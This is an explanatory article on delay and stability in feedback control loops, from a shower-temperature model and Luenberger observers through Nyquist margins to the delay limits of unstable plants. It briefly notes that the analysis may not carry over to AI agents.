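# Observer speed, delay and stability in feedback control, and what they imply for supervising fast automated systems

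## Feedback loops, observers and delay

Feedback control means measuring what a process is doing, comparing the measurement with a target, and acting on the difference. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way, and cruise control does the same for a car's speed. The flyball governor, which closed a steam engine's throttle as the engine sped up, helped make James Watt's engine a success. Engineers call the process being controlled the *plant*, whether it is an aircraft, a pendulum or a market.

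In the textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) describe the basic feedback loop as sensing, computation and actuation. A designer can use such a loop to stabilize an unstable aircraft or build a precise amplifier from imprecise parts. But feedback can also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system, as Åström (2020) notes in *Feedback Fundamentals*.

A shower with an electric heater can be controlled by a feedback loop. The plant is the water on its way from the heater to the shower head. A sensor near the head measures the temperature. An *observer*, an algorithm that combines measurements with a model of the plant, estimates what the sensor does not measure, such as the temperature of the water still in the pipe. (Many simple loops have no observer and pass the measurement straight to the controller.) The controller uses that estimate to set the heater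 power, and the actuator, here the heating element, delivers it. The sensor then measures the resulting change in water temperature, and the loop repeats. Every stage takes some time. The *delay*, written τ, is the time between an event that calls for a correction and the correction itself.

### How a late correction causes oscillation

A person at the tap does the work of sensor, observer and controller at once. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, models the situation in one line:

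T′(t) = −k T(t − τ)

T is the difference between the water temperature the bather feels and a comfortable one, the prime marks a rate of change, and k measures how hard the bather turns the tap for each degree of difference. The temperature changes at a rate proportional to the difference τ seconds earlier.

Suppose the water is 10 degrees too cold, the delay is 5 seconds and k is 0.2 per second. Once the first correction comes through, the water warms by 2 degrees a second and reaches the right temperature 5 seconds later. But the bather felt cold throughout those 5 seconds and kept turning up the heat, and the results are still in the pipe. After another 5 seconds the water is 5 degrees too hot, even though each adjustment was right for the temperature the bather felt at the time.

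With these numbers the swings die out. If the bather reacts twice as hard (k = 0.4), the first overshoot reaches 15 degrees too hot and the next swing reaches about 21 degrees too cold. The MIT OpenCourseWare textbook chapter *Stability* explains that, in general, instability results when the overcorrection is larger than the initial error. The swings then grow exponentially until some limit in the equipment stops the growth, often leaving a steady oscillation.

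In Budd's equation, the product kτ determines whether the temperature settles. Below 1/e, about 0.37, it settles without oscillating. Between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, it oscillates before settling, and above π/2 the oscillation grows. A bather with twice the delay can therefore keep the temperature just as stable by reacting half as hard, but will stand in cold water for longer.

A real heater behaves in much the same way. In the University of Cambridge's *Process Control*, a laboratory exercise, students control a shower heater whose thermometer is 2.5 metres downstream. As they raise the gain (the heater power applied per degree of error), the temperature at first responds faster, then begins to oscillate, and can eventually swing widely. They also measure the delay at flows of 1,500 and 3,000 cubic centimetres of water a minute. The delay is shorter at the higher flow because the water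 moves through the tube faster.

### State, poles and three kinds of plant

A good thermostat switches the heater off before the room reaches the set temperature, because the heating plant and the sensor both lag, as Åström and Murray explain. Anticipating well requires knowing the plant's *state*, the set of quantities that, with future inputs, determines how the plant will evolve, and not just the latest reading. An astronomer who knows the planets' present positions and velocities can predict their motion without knowing how they moved before. In the shower, the state includes the temperature of the water all along the pipe, so a bather who goes by feel alone doesn't know most of it.

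A plant's *poles* determine how it moves without correction. Each pole is a number that sets how fast one pattern of motion, or *mode*, decays or grows. Three one-line equations cover the cases that matter here. In each, x is the plant's deviation from where it should be, and u is the correction or disturbance acting on it.

A *stable* plant follows x′ = −ax + u, with a > 0. When u = 0, a deviation shrinks as e^(−at). The pole is −a, and the *time constant* 1/a is the time a deviation takes to fall to 37% of its starting size. A warm room in cold weather behaves roughly this way when the heating stops, as its temperature drifts back to the outdoor temperature.

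An *integrating* plant obeys x′ = u and has its pole at zero. It adds up its input, like a water tank with no outlet, so a deviation stays as it is until something removes it. Budd's shower is an integrating plant because the bather's adjustments accumulate.

An *unstable* plant obeys x′ = px + u, with p positive. If uncorrected, a deviation grows as e^(pt), so its *doubling time* is 0.693/p. The usual example is a stick balanced upright. For an idealised stick, Åström gives p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ is the length. At one metre, p is about 3.1 per second and the lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. At ten centimetres, it doubles about every 0.07 seconds. The Wright brothers' Flyer was also unstable, so its pilot had to correct it continuously.

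The table compares the three with a and p both set to 0.1 per second.

| Plant | Pole (per second) | A deviation of 1, after 30 seconds | Under a small constant push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | −0.1 | 0.05 | Settles at a fixed offset |
| Integrating | 0 | 1 | Drifts at a steady rate |
| Unstable | +0.1 | 20 | Runs away exponentially |

Plants with several state variables have several poles. Some come in pairs of complex numbers, which represent oscillations, and their real part determines whether the oscillation dies out or grows. All of this is exact only for *linear* plants, in which doubling the input doubles the response. For most real plants, it holds approximately for small deviations around an operating point. For example, the stick's lean stops doubling well before the stick reaches the floor.

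### What an observer does

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. For instance, a sensor may measure an aircraft's position but not its velocity. Differentiating the position measurements gives an estimate of velocity, but measurement noise makes it inaccurate. Another crude option is to run a model beside the plant on the same inputs and take the missing quantities from the model.

For a linear plant with several state variables, write x for the whole list of them, u for the inputs and y for the measurements:

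x′ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx

A, B and C are matrices, or tables of fixed numbers. A sets how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs act on it, and C which parts or combinations of it the sensors measure. A simulation without sensor correction copies the first equation and starts from a guessed state. Even with a perfect model, its error e obeys e′ = Ae and so has the plant's own poles. The error grows if the plant is unstable, and if the plant is stable it fades at the plant's own rate, which may be too slow to be useful.

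The *Luenberger observer* repairs this by adding a correction from the measurements. It takes its name from David Luenberger, whose paper *An introduction to observers*, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional body, set out the framework that is still standard in teaching and practice. Its equation is

x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

where x̂ is the estimate of the state. The term Ax̂ is the model's forecast of how the state will change by itself, and Bu adds the effect of the commands the controller has just sent. Cx̂ is the reading the sensors would give if the estimate were right, so y − Cx̂ is the part of the actual reading that the model failed to predict. The observer gain L sets how far that mismatch moves each component of the estimate, including components that no sensor measures.

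Subtracting this equation from the plant's gives

x′ − x̂′ = Ax + Bu − Ax̂ − Bu − L(Cx − Cx̂)

The inputs cancel. With e = x − x̂ for the estimation error, what remains is

e′ = (A − LC)e

The plant determines A and the sensors determine C, but the designer chooses L and so sets how fast the error decays. For the one-line unstable plant with a sensor that measures x directly, the error obeys e′ = (p − L)e, so any L above p makes it shrink. With L = 5p, the error shrinks as e^(−4pt), four times the rate at which the plant's state grows without control.

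Åström and Murray prove that for any *observable* plant with one input and one output, the designer can place the poles of A − LC anywhere. A plant is observable if a record of its inputs and measurements over some stretch of time is enough to work out its state. In one of their examples, the only measurement is a car's sideways distance from its intended path. The observer also recovers the car's turning rate, and in simulation the error in its estimates settles within about three car lengths of travel.

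The speed of those poles is the *observer bandwidth*. The error equation sets no upper limit on it because the equation leaves out noise. Lund University (2017) points out in its course slides that fast observer poles also make the estimate sensitive to measurement noise. The designer therefore has to compromise between fast convergence and low sensitivity to noise. A *Kalman filter* is an observer of the same form, with L calculated from the statistics of the noise and the disturbances.

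The equation also assumes that y is current. If the reading arrives late, no choice of L can remove the delay.

### Sine waves round the loop

Following a disturbance through the loop second by second, as with the shower, quickly becomes laborious, so engineers usually ask what the loop does to a sine wave. If the input to a stable linear plant is a steady sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and shifted in time. The ratio of output size to input size is the *gain*, and the shift, as a fraction of a cycle, is the *phase*. Gain and phase at every frequency make up the *frequency response*. Since nearly any signal is a sum of sine waves, the frequency response is enough to work out how a linear plant will respond to nearly any input. Frequency, written ω, is in radians per second here, and a full cycle is 2π radians or 360 degrees.

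If we cut a feedback loop at one point and send in a sine wave, the *loop gain* is the size of the wave that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the size of the wave sent in. The loop gain is usually well above 1 for slow waves, so the feedback corrects strongly. It falls below 1 for fast waves, because the plant responds too weakly to follow them. The *gain crossover frequency*, ωc, is the frequency in between at which the loop gain is 1.

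*Bandwidth* is the range of frequencies over which the working loop follows commands, by convention up to the frequency where its response falls to about 0.71 of its value for slow commands. In many loops this frequency is near ωc, and people use either as a measure of loop speed. A loop with ωc at 2 radians per second makes its corrections over about half a second.

A pure delay is the simplest element to put through this test. What comes out at time t is what went in at time t − τ, so sin(ωt) becomes

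sin(ω(t − τ)) = sin(ωt − ωτ)

A delay of τ seconds does not change the size of a sine wave, because its gain is 1 at every frequency, according to lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian technical university. It makes a wave of frequency ω radians per second lag by ωτ radians, or 57.3 ωτ degrees. A delay of 0.2 seconds therefore adds 6 degrees of lag at 0.5 radians per second, 57 degrees at 5, and 115 degrees at 10. A slow sensor is a milder problem. A simple first-order sensor shrinks fast signals as well as making them lag, but its lag never exceeds 90 degrees, whereas the lag from a delay keeps growing with frequency.

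Feedback works by subtraction, so a correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error it should cancel. If the correction is at least as large as the error, the oscillation persists or grows. In the shower example, the integrating plant turns sin(ωt) into a wave of size 1/ω that lags by a quarter of a cycle. The loop gain is therefore k/ω, which equals 1 at the crossover frequency ω = k. At that frequency the delay adds a lag of kτ, so the total lag reaches half a cycle when π/2 + kτ = π. This gives kτ = π/2, the boundary Budd found. Each oscillation then takes four times the delay, or 20 seconds for a 5-second pipe. A loop's *stability margin* is its distance from this boundary.

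So a delay that hardly matters in a slow loop can destabilize a fast one. If the plant is stable or integrating, the designer can often slow the loop down and accept disturbances that last longer. An unstable plant rules this out because, as Åström puts it in his list of limitations, unstable poles require a high bandwidth, while delays limit the bandwidth a loop can achieve.

### Judging whether a loop is fast enough

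Someone faced with a particular loop can take the steps in this order:

1. Add up the delays all the way round, and find how much more delay the loop could take before it became unstable.
2. Find out whether the plant is unstable. If it is, compare its doubling time with the delay by computing pτ, because beyond a certain value no ordinary controller will hold the plant with a usable margin.
3. Choose the observer's speed, weighing quick convergence against noise.
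4. Set the measuring rate, and check that the measurements carry enough information to keep up with the plant.
5. If the delay is still too long, see whether a model can predict across it.
6. Work out whether an alarm would leave enough time to stop the plant when correction fails.
7. Where a person closes the loop, include the time that person takes to notice, decide and act.
8. If the person is too slow, give the fast limits to automatic equipment and leave the person to supervise at a slower pace.
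9. Before applying any of these numbers to an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), check that it has anything resembling a pole or a steady delay.

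## Adding up the delay and finding the stability margin

A delay budget lists every wait between an event in the plant and the correction that answers it. The usual entries are sensing, filtering, waiting for the next sample, transmission, computation, decision and actuation. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, trace delays to signal transmission, to computation such as image processing, and to physical transport, like the water's trip along the shower pipe. (An LTI controller is a linear controller whose rule does not change with time.)

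Filters also add delay, but they are easy to leave off the list because they don't appear to wait for anything. If a filter smooths a noisy signal by averaging the last 20 milliseconds of readings, its output lags the signal by about 10 milliseconds.

### What sampling adds

A digital controller reads its sensor at regular intervals, calculates a command and holds that command until the next one is ready. This sample-and-hold adds an effective delay of half a sampling period on average, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on digital control (2010). If we ignore calculation time, the reading behind a command is fresh when the command is issued and almost a full period old just before the next update, so its average age is half a period. A smooth line through the midpoints of the held steps is the original signal delayed by that amount.

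Half a period is the right delay to use for a slow wave that the controller samples many times per cycle. For a single event, periodic inspection can add up to a full period of delay. If a guard walks past a boiler every hour and the boiler starts to leak one minute after a visit, 59 minutes go by before anyone notices. A safety calculation should therefore use the full period.

Machine Design's *Sampling made simple* adds up the delay in a motor controller that takes 1,000 samples a second. The hold contributes half a millisecond. The controller calculates velocity by subtracting one position reading from the next, which gives the velocity half a sampling interval earlier and adds another half millisecond. The calculation takes 65% of the sampling interval, bringing the total to 1.65 milliseconds. At a gain crossover frequency of 100 cycles a second, the delay produces 59 degrees of phase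 lag, enough to destabilize almost any loop according to the article. Sampling four times as often cuts the lag to about 15 degrees, provided the calculation speeds up in proportion. According to the MIT notes, the sampling period is also the time available for computing the command, so shortening it may require better hardware.

### Lumping small lags into one delay

Some elements respond at once but sluggishly, such as a motor that takes a while to reach the speed it was told to run at. These are lags rather than pure delays, and a real loop may have half a dozen of them. Skogestad (2003), in *Simple analytic rules for model reduction and PID controller tuning*, gives a way to replace them with a single *effective delay*. (PID controllers, the commonest kind in industry, act on the error, its running total and its rate of change.)

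His *half rule* ranks the time constants from largest to smallest. The largest, plus half of the second largest, becomes the plant's time constant in the model. The effective delay is the sum of the other half, all the smaller time constants, the pure delays and half the sampling period. If the plant first moves the wrong way, the delay also includes the time constant of that reversal.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, work through a process with lags of 6, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.4 seconds, a wrong-way response of 0.8 seconds and a pure delay of 1.2 seconds. The effective delay is

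1.2 + 0.8 + 1.25 + 2.5 + 0.4 = 6.15 seconds

and the retained time constant is 6 + 1.25 = 7.25 seconds. Someone who counted only the pure delay would be out by a factor of five.

The half rule is empirical. Skogestad chose it so that controllers tuned with his formulas would keep about the same robustness across many processes. Counting every lag in full as delay would be more cautious, because a delay is harder to control than a lag of the same length.

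### A budget in milliseconds

Suppose a camera guides a motorised arm, and the controller takes a sample every 20 milliseconds. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Typical (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure and readout | 8 | 8 |
| Smoothing filter | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting for the next sample | 10 | 20 |
| Transmission over a shared network | 3 | 18 |
| Image processing | 12 | 16 |
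| Choosing the command | 2 | 3 |
| Motor response | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 80 |

The filter and the motor are lags, but the table counts both in full as delay. The half rule would count only 5 of the motor's 10 milliseconds. At low frequencies, a lag and a delay of the same length shift the phase by nearly the same amount. At 10 radians a second, a 10-millisecond lag shifts it by 5.71 degrees and a 10-millisecond delay by 5.73.

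Image processing typically adds the most delay, but in the worst case waiting and transmission each add more. A dedicated cable might therefore help more than a faster image processor.

### The Nyquist criterion

Whether 80 milliseconds is too long depends on the rest of the loop. The standard test comes from Harry Nyquist, who studied the feedback amplifiers that his colleague Harold Black had proposed for telephone lines. Black's amplifiers worked best with a loop gain far above 1. Nyquist later recalled that this was puzzling, since a signal that comes back larger than it left should grow on every trip.

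The test plots the wave that returns from one trip round the loop as a point on a plane. The point's distance from the centre is the loop gain, and its angle is the phase. Plotting this point for every frequency traces a curve, which engineers complete with its mirror image for negative frequencies. The *critical point* is −1, where the wave returns at its original size but half a cycle late, so an oscillation sustains itself with no input.

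If everything in the loop is stable or a simple integrator, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve does not encircle −1. Åström and Murray suggest imagining a pin stuck in the plane at −1, with a string tied from the pin to a point on the curve. Slide that end of the string along the whole curve, and if the string hasn't wound round the pin, the loop is stable. (For an unstable plant the curve must instead wind round −1 anticlockwise, once for each unstable pole, so feedback that is too weak also fails.)

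Most loops allow a shortcut for checking stability. If the lag grows steadily with frequency and passes half a cycle only once, the loop is stable when its gain is below 1 at the frequency where the lag equals half a cycle.

The exceptions require the full criterion. Åström and Murray give a loop in which a wave of 2 radians a second returns half a cycle late and 12 times larger, and a wave of 3 radians a second returns half a cycle late and 4.5 times larger. The loop is stable because the curve makes no net turn round −1. Following a signal round the loop in one's head, as in the shower example, would lead one to expect it to blow up. Turning the gain down by a factor of 6 puts −1 between the two crossings and makes the loop unstable.

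Delay is easy to include without approximation because it just rotates each point on the curve clockwise by ωτ radians, leaving its distance from the origin unchanged. Checking stability by calculating the closed loop's poles, by contrast, usually requires an approximate formula for the delay, as Skogestad and Postlethwaite note.

### Gain margin and phase margin

The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the curve reaches −1. The *phase margin* is the extra lag at the gain crossover frequency that would bring the curve to −1. Skogestad and Postlethwaite ask for a gain margin above 2 and a phase margin of at least 30 degrees. Åström and Murray consider gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable.

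Loops with less margin than this are stable in theory but behave badly. One of Skogestad and Postlethwaite's examples, tuned with rules that Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942, has a gain margin of 1.63 and a phase margin of 19 degrees. When the target changes, the output overshoots by 62% and takes more than 65 seconds to settle.

Good values of both margins don't guarantee robustness, either. Åström and Murray construct a loop with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees whose response still oscillates badly, because its curve passes close to −1 at a point where neither margin is measured. The shortest distance from the curve to −1 is a safer single measure, and in this loop it is only 0.27. That distance equals 1/Ms, where the *sensitivity peak* Ms is the largest factor by which feedback amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. Keeping Ms below 2 guarantees a gain margin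 of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees.

### From phase margin to delay margin

The *delay margin* is the extra delay that a stable loop can take before it becomes unstable. Call the extra delay δ. It leaves the loop gain unchanged, so the gain crossover frequency stays where it was. At that frequency it adds a lag of ωcδ radians. The loop reaches the edge of instability when this lag uses up the phase margin, φ:

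ωcδ = φ, so δ = φ/ωc

The phase margin has to be in radians to calculate the delay margin. A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians a second has a delay margin of 0.079 seconds. With the same phase margin and a crossover frequency of 1 radian a second, the delay margin is 0.79 seconds. The badly tuned loop has a phase margin of only 19 degrees, but it crosses over at 0.236 radians a second, so its delay margin is 1.44 seconds, 18 times that of the first loop.

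If the camera-guided arm's motor turns a command into a speed, the arm's position is an integrating plant, which contributes 90 degrees of lag at every frequency. At a crossover of 10 radians a second, the typical delay of 50 milliseconds adds 29 degrees of lag. This leaves a phase margin of 61 degrees, so the loop can tolerate another 107 milliseconds of delay before it becomes unstable. The worst-case delay of 80 milliseconds adds 46 degrees, leaving a margin of 44 degrees, or another 77 milliseconds. The loop is stable in both cases, but at a crossover of 20 radians a second it would become unstable at a total delay of 79 milliseconds, just below the worst case.

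Some loops have several crossover frequencies because the gain rises again at a resonance. The delay margin is then the smallest value of φ/ωc over all of them, as Middleton and Miller set out, and the smallest phase margin can be the wrong place to look. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a flexible structure that rings at 0.5 and 2 radians a second, and whose loop gain crosses 1 at four frequencies. Working these out from their equation gives:

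| Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Phase margin (degrees) | Phase margin ÷ frequency (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 270 | 16.4 |
| 0.71 | 90 | 2.2 |
| 1.41 | 270 | 3.3 |
| 3.49 | 90 | 0.45 |

A delay of half a second would destabilize this loop at its highest crossover frequency, even though the loop has a phase margin of 90 degrees, which corresponds to more than two seconds of delay at 0.71 radians a second. Åström and Murray recommend the delay margin as the more relevant measure when the gain has several peaks at high frequencies.

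### The delayed integrator in full

Budd's shower equation, x′(t) = −k x(t − τ), is simple enough to solve without drawing a curve. Linear equations of this kind have solutions of the form e^(λt). Substituting that in and dividing by e^(λt) gives

λ = −k e^(−λτ)

Infinitely many complex values of λ satisfy such an equation, according to *Linear stability analysis of delay differential equations*, an online appendix on biological circuits. The system is stable if every one of them has a negative real part. Multiplying both sides by τ and writing z for λτ turns the equation into

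z e^z = −kτ

which is why only the product kτ matters.

For real z, the left side has a minimum of −1/e at z = −1, so real solutions exist only for kτ up to 1/e. In that range, the slowest mode decays without oscillating, and so does a steady starting deviation. Above 1/e, every solution is complex and the response oscillates.

At the boundary between decaying and growing oscillation, λ is purely imaginary. Setting λ = iω gives kτ = π/2, the same limit we found with the sine-wave test in the opening section. If kτ is larger, a mode grows exponentially.

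The equation depends on x(t − τ), so to calculate a response we need to know x over the whole interval of length τ before the start, not just its starting value, as Cook explains in *Differential equation with a small delay*. Suppose τ = 1 second and the deviation has been 1 for the second before the correction begins.

With k = 0.3, the deviation falls to 0.70 after one second, 0.45 after two and 0.28 after three. It then shrinks by about 39% every second and never changes sign.

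With k = 1, the product kτ is the same as in the first shower example, so the first overshoot is again half the original error. Each later swing is a little under half the size of the one before, and a full cycle takes 4.7 seconds.

With k = 2, the response matches that of the bather who reacted twice as hard, and each later swing is about 38% larger than the last. The controller alone now causes the growing swings, since without it the deviation would have stayed at 1.

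Skogestad's recommended setting for fast control falls between the first two of these. For an integrating plant it is kτ = 0.5, which gives a gain margin of about 3 and a phase margin of about 61 degrees. The delay could grow to about three times its expected value before the loop became unstable. The arm with its typical delay has exactly this setting.

### Gentle correction and what it costs

The same trade-off between gain and delay appears in Åström and Murray's model of internet congestion control, where senders slow down when a router drops their packets. With the delay fixed, increasing the link's capacity raises the loop gain and eventually makes the loop unstable.

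Strong correction can even destabilize a plant that would have settled if left alone. Take the stable plant from the opening section, with a = 0.1 per second, and add a delayed correction:

x′(t) = −0.1 x(t) − k x(t − τ)

If k is below 0.1, the loop gain is below 1 at every frequency. The Nyquist curve then can't reach −1 however far the delay rotates it, so even a correction that arrives an hour late doesn't make the loop unstable. If k is 0.2, the loop gain crosses 1 at 0.173 radians a second with a phase margin of 120 degrees, which gives a delay margin of 12 seconds. A delay of 20 seconds exceeds that margin, so the oscillations grow.

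Gentle correction rejects disturbances poorly. Suppose a constant push would hold this plant 10 units from its target without correction. With k = 0.05, the offset shrinks only to 6.7 units. With k = 0.2, it would shrink to 3.3, but only if the delay were short enough for the loop to settle. A controller that also acts on the accumulated error can remove a constant offset, but with a long delay it has to do so slowly. Gentle correction also doesn't help much against a disturbance that comes and goes within a few delays, because the disturbance is over before most of the correction arrives.

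Skogestad, in *PID tuning using the SIMC rule*, gives a range for the closed-loop response time. It runs from a response time equal to the effective delay up to the slowest response that still keeps the effects of disturbances acceptable. He prefers the slow end when nothing requires fast control, because a slower response puts less strain on the equipment and makes the loop more robust and less sensitive to noise. Sometimes the range is empty, because even the slowest acceptable response is faster than the delay permits. Retuning the same controller won't help then, so someone has to shorten the delay, reduce the disturbances or accept larger deviations.

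### Where these calculations usually go wrong

A common mistake is to use the average delay when the worst case matters. For example, suppose a controller with gain k samples an integrating plant every T seconds and holds its command in between. Over each interval the deviation changes by −kT times its sampled value, so each sample is 1 − kT times the previous one, and the swings grow once kT exceeds 2. Putting the average delay, T/2, into the formula for a constant delay gives a limit of kT = π, about 3.1, so the formula wrongly predicts stability when kT is between 2 and π. The half-period rule is inaccurate here because the oscillation at the limit has only two samples per cycle.

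Even rare worst cases can matter. The arm makes 50 corrections a second, so a coincidence of delays with a one-in-a-million chance per correction happens every five or six hours on average. One late correction may do no harm, but a busy network tends to produce many in a row, and then the worst-case column describes the loop better than the typical one.

Phase margins often appear without the crossover frequency, which is needed to calculate how much extra delay a loop can tolerate. If an engineer raises the crossover frequency tenfold while keeping the phase margin at 45 degrees, the loop can tolerate only a tenth as much extra delay, though the engineer may believe that its robustness hasn't changed.

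Varying delay is harder to deal with because the formula φ/ωc assumes that the delay stays constant while the loop runs. Middleton and Miller observe that the delay is often uncertain while its maximum may be known. Designing for that maximum may not be enough, since a loop that is stable at every constant delay up to the maximum can still be unstable when the delay keeps changing. For the delayed integrator the difference is small. A classical theorem guarantees stability for any pattern of variation as long as k times the maximum delay is below 3/2, compared with π/2 for a constant delay. That result doesn't carry over to other plants, so where the delay varies a lot the designer should simulate the loop with realistic delays, or make the delay constant by holding every message until the maximum delay has passed.

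## When an unstable plant moves too fast to be controlled

Slowing the loop down, the usual remedy for a long delay, doesn't work for an unstable plant. Correction that is too weak lets the deviation keep growing, while correction that is too strong combines with the delay to cause growing oscillations. The range of workable settings between them narrows as the delay grows and eventually disappears. Its width depends mainly on pτ, the unstable pole multiplied by the delay.

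### Proportional correction

Suppose the correction is proportional to the deviation τ seconds earlier:

x′(t) = p x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Without delay this is x′ = (p − k)x, so the deviation shrinks only if k is greater than p.

To find how much delay the loop can take, we can use the delay margin, φ/ωc. The loop gain at frequency ω is k/√(ω² + p²), which equals 1 at the crossover frequency ωc = √(k² − p²). The plant's lag there is 180 degrees minus arctan(ωc/p), so the phase margin without delay is arctan(ωc/p). The loop therefore stays stable as long as

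τ < arctan(ωc/p)/ωc

The arctangent of any positive number is smaller than the number itself, so the right-hand side is always less than 1/p. It approaches 1/p as k decreases towards p. Proportional feedback can therefore stabilize this plant only if k > p and pτ < 1.

| Gain k | Crossover frequency | Longest delay | The same, in doubling times | Offset under a constant push d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
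| 1.1p | 0.46p | 0.94/p | 1.35 | 10 d/p |
| 1.5p | 1.12p | 0.75/p | 1.09 | 2 d/p |
| 2p | 1.73p | 0.60/p | 0.87 | 1 d/p |
| 5p | 4.90p | 0.28/p | 0.40 | 0.25 d/p |

The gain that tolerates the most delay is also the least useful, because at k = 1.1p a constant push moves the plant far from its target and a 10% loss of gain makes the loop unstable.

If the delay is known, the gain that gives the largest phase margin is k = √(p/τ). Lowering the gain from this value reduces the margin because of the unstable pole, while raising it does so because of the delay. Even at this gain, the phase margin is 54 degrees at pτ = 0.1, 28 degrees at 0.33 and 16 degrees at 0.5. Textbooks usually recommend at least 30 degrees, so a plain proportional controller falls short of that once pτ reaches about a third of its theoretical limit.

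### How fast the loop has to be

Better controllers are still limited by both the unstable pole and the delay. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), from Lund University's control department, gives a rule of thumb for each. An unstable pole at p adds more than 90 degrees of phase lag at frequencies below p, so the crossover frequency should be above p. A delay of τ adds 90 degrees of lag at about 1.6/τ, so the crossover frequency should be below that. Both conditions can hold only if pτ is less than about 1.6, and a loop near that value would have little stability margin.

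Åström includes the desired robustness in the requirement:

ωc ≥ p √((Ms + 1)/(Ms − 1))

For a sensitivity peak Ms of 2, the crossover frequency should be at least 1.73 times the unstable pole p. For an Ms of 1.4, it should be at least 2.45p. These values are close to an older rule that the closed-loop bandwidth should be at least 2p. Looze and Freudenberg (1991), in *Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles*, gave that rule a theoretical basis by calculating how much the peak of the closed-loop response must rise if the bandwidth is too low.

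Åström's formula is a guide for designing ordinary loops and isn't a strict limit. With no delay, the loop in the table with k = 1.5p has an Ms of exactly 2, even though it crosses over at only 1.12p. However, it doubles the effect of slow disturbances, which most designers want feedback to reduce.

### The least possible sensitivity peak

Another of Åström's inequalities is a strict limit for linear controllers:

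Ms ≥ e^(pτ)

Ms is the most that a feedback loop amplifies disturbances at any frequency. With any controller, it is at least the factor by which an uncorrected deviation grows during the delay. If the deviation doubles before a correction can arrive, Ms is at least 2. Designers commonly keep Ms below 2, which requires a delay shorter than one doubling time.

A similar limit applies to the closed loop's response to commands, written T, and the Lund lecture has the ingredients of a short proof. When the command is a steady sine wave of size 1, T gives the size and phase of the output. The same formula gives a value for a signal that grows as e^(pt). At that growth rate the plant's own response is infinite, so T must equal 1.

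A delay of τ multiplies a signal growing as e^(pt) by e^(−pτ), because it outputs the signal's earlier, smaller value. The rest of the loop must compensate with a factor of e^(pτ). The maximum modulus principle implies that a stable system's largest response to sine waves is at least as large as its response to any growing exponential. A delay doesn't change the size of sine waves, so the peak of T must also be at least e^(pτ).

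### A limit for every LTI controller

Proportional control fails at pτ = 1, and more elaborate LTI controllers also have a limit. Middleton and Miller proved that if the plant has a real unstable pole p, no single LTI controller keeps the loop stable for every delay from 0 to τ once τ reaches 2/p.

Their proof swaps the delay for a simpler element that also leaves the size of every sine wave unchanged, which engineers call an *all-pass* element. Its lag at frequency ω is 2 arctan(ω/z), where z is a number we can choose. The element also blocks one particular growing signal, e^(zt). The argument then runs as follows:

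1. Start with any controller that stabilizes the plant without delay, and insert the element with z very large. It adds almost no lag, so the loop stays stable.
2. Lower z gradually towards p. At z = p the element blocks e^(pt), the signal the controller needs in order to notice that the plant is running away. No controller can then stabilize the loop.
3. Somewhere on the way, at a value of z no lower than p, the loop must reach the edge of instability. At that point a wave of some frequency ω returns at its original size, half a cycle late.
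4. Replace the element with a pure delay that has the same lag at this frequency, τ = 2 arctan(ω/z)/ω. The wave returns exactly as before, so the loop isn't stable with this delay either.
5. Because arctan(ω/z) is less than ω/z, this delay is less than 2/z, and so less than 2/p.

Every controller therefore fails at some delay shorter than 2/p. To help explain this number, Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, a course at KTH in Stockholm, treats a delay τ as roughly equivalent to an element of this kind with z = 2/τ. When τ is 2/p, z equals p, and the element blocks exactly the signal needed to stabilize the plant.

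The bound is tight if the plant has only one unstable pole and doesn't initially respond in the wrong direction. For such plants, Middleton and Miller construct controllers whose delay margins come as close to 2/p as one likes. But they warn that these controllers may have poor sensitivity and poor margins, and don't intend them for practical use.

A calculation shows how fragile such a loop can be. Let the wave that returns from one trip round the loop be

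L(iω) = 1.001 (p + iω) / ((iω − p)(1 + 0.1iω/p))

This loop has a delay margin of 1.78/p, almost 80% more than any proportional controller can achieve. But for very slow signals the curve passes within 0.001 of −1, so Ms is at least 1,000. A gain loss of just over 0.1% makes the loop unstable.

The theorem applies when the delay is uncertain and may be anywhere between 0 and τ. If the delay is known and constant, a controller designed for that value can in principle stabilize the plant at delays longer than 2/p by predicting across the delay, but the limit Ms ≥ e^(pτ) still applies. The theorem also doesn't cover controllers that change with time. Middleton and Miller cite earlier work in which linear time-varying controllers achieve delay margins as large as desired. However, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* that abandoning linear time-invariant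 (LTI) control for robustness sacrifices other aspects of performance.

### Other kinds of unstable plant

Middleton and Miller show that the delay margin has no upper limit if the plant's only unstable poles are at zero, as in the shower. The designer can always accommodate a longer delay by making the loop slower.

An oscillation that neither grows nor decays has a pair of imaginary poles, and its delay limit is 2π/ω, or one full cycle. This limit is also tight if the plant has no other awkward features. It is larger than the limit for a real pole because a correction that arrives almost a whole cycle late is nearly back in phase.

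For an oscillation that grows, the limit depends on the angle of the poles. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, combine Middleton and Miller's results in one formula. For poles at distance r from the origin and angle θ from the real axis, the upper limit is

(π sin θ + 2 max{cos θ, θ sin θ})/r

At θ = 0 this gives 2/r, the limit for a real pole. It gives 3.6/r at 45 degrees and 2π/r at 90 degrees.

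Some plants first move the wrong way when corrected. Control engineers describe this with a *right-half-plane zero*, z, where a lower z means a slower reversal. For a plant with one unstable pole p below z, Middleton and Miller's limit on the delay margin falls to 2/p − 2/z, which approaches zero as z approaches p.

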